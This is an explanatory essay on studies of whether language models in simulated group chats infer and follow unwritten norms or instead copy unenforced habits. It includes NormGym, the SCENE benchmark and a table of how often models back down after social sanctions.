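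Even with a record of its last ten discussions, the newcomer rarely followed the norm, including when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. This is only limited evidence against pasting the family's group chat into a prompt, because the newcomer wasn't told that the group had a norm. Its instructions were only to find constructive ways to restart a discussion if the others wouldn't engage. Adding a sentence such as "this group has an unwritten rule" would have made the comparison fairer.

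The researchers then added a second model, which does receive instructions about patterns or norms, to edit the newcomer's message before it goes out. The simplest version makes the message consistent with the other models' past messages, and it followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time. Another version states the norm first and then applies it. It followed the norm 63 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. If the model states the norm incorrectly, every message based on that statement will be wrong too, so explicit reasoning about norms can be worse than imitation when the model reasons badly.

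The most elaborate version reasons about beliefs. It records its own guess at the norm, infers what each of the others believes the norm is, and uses the record of the discussion to criticise its guess. In a small follow-up with Qwen3 8B, this version followed the norm 20.0 per cent of the time. Having it also infer what the others thought of the newcomer raised this to 21.1 per cent and increased the model calls needed to update the guess from five to seven.

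The standard errors were nearly 15 points because the follow-up covered only six norms and results varied greatly between them. Both versions were tested on the same norms, so the large standard errors don't by themselves rule out a small benefit. But most of the gain came from one norm about paragraphs, and the changes on the other five were small or negative, so the result gives little reason to use the extra reasoning.

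A newcomer also has to distinguish the norm from habits that nobody enforces. Wynn and colleagues gave the other models such habits and found that versions of the editor that followed the norm more often also copied more of the habits. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The editor identified this norm but decided that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

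A further experiment limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other models habits such as opening with a sonnet, so copying a habit left fewer words for the rest of the message. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy and norm following both fell by more than half. The researchers contrast this with a 2016 study in which young children copied pointless actions less when copying had a downside.

The researchers conclude that models imitate behaviour without working out what the group enforces. The simplest editor is weak evidence for this because it was told to match the other models' style. The editors that had to find the norm are stronger evidence because they still included the other models' habits. Comparing accepted messages with rejected ones reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

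NormGym reported a more encouraging result for a stronger model. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been perfect and gave every other customer an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after each move. The model stayed perfect on six. On one of the other two, it mistook the pauses for signs of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the forbidden door. These norms were easy for the model, so the experiment may understate the problem.

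In everyday life, copying too much is often harmless. If an earlier guest added two hearts to a late-night message to Maya's sister, an assistant could copy them without doing damage. But if that guest had also invented an illness and received a warm reply, the assistant might conclude that the family expects an excuse.

### Hidden norms in group chats

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), the most lifelike of these tests, places models in simulated group chats. In one kind of chat, students react to exam results and answer bad news with dark jokes. A newcomer who sends earnest sympathy breaks the norm. The other members might respond with an eye-roll emoji, change the subject, mock the message or ignore it.

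The test has 14 norms in seven opposing pairs, so a joke may be expected in one chat and out of place in another where sympathy is expected instead. A model can't do well on both sides of a pair by keeping to its usual style. It can write a message, react with an emoji or stay silent, and each chat lasts at most eight turns. The researchers ran 1,000 chats for each of six models.

They measured how often a model backed down within three turns of a sanction, for example by apologising or changing its tone. They also measured the correlation between how many examples of the norm a model had seen before its first violation and how often it broke the norm afterwards. A negative correlation means that models that had seen more examples broke the norm less often.

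| Model | Backed down after a sanction (%) | Correlation between earlier examples and later violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3 | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7 | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9 | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7 | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3 | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6 | 0.007 |

A general apology counts as backing down, so a model can back down without understanding what it did wrong. Models backed down more often after a direct complaint (80.4 per cent) than after mockery (61.4 per cent). A direct complaint identifies the violation and may include what to do instead, so responding to it is closer to following an instruction than to working out a norm.

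The correlations suggest that the two strongest models learned something from other people's behaviour. They could also arise because some norms were easier to follow, so the models took longer to break them and saw more examples first. The four open models showed no clear correlation, which is some reason to doubt that easier norms fully explain the correlations in the two strongest models.

Even if the two models did learn from others, the result doesn't contradict NormGym. Training data contains many examples of friends joking about bad news, so a few dark jokes may be enough for a model to recognise the style, but it has no examples of a café where customers move only on even-numbered turns. The norm in Maya's family is probably somewhere in between, since telling a relative instead of the bride is unusual but easy to understand.

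Jacniacki and Bilski used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write the scenarios, play the other members and score the chats. They acknowledge that it may favour Gemini 3.1 Pro. They report only spot checks of its scoring and no comparison with how real groups would react. However, the members it played broke the norm in only 2.1 per cent of chats.

The models also showed strong habits when tested on opposing norms. On average, they complied 99.3 per cent of the time when a group used first names, but only 64.3 per cent of the time when it used titles. They also complied more often with norms that called for full answers than with those that called for short ones. The researchers think that the models' default style overrides what the group does. The two sides of a pair may not be equally difficult, since a model could break a norm about titles in any message that addresses someone, but would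 rarely break one about first names by accident. Still, all six models leaned towards informality, so an assistant might well open a note with "Hi Priya!" even after reading a whole family chat in which everyone calls her "Mrs Rao".
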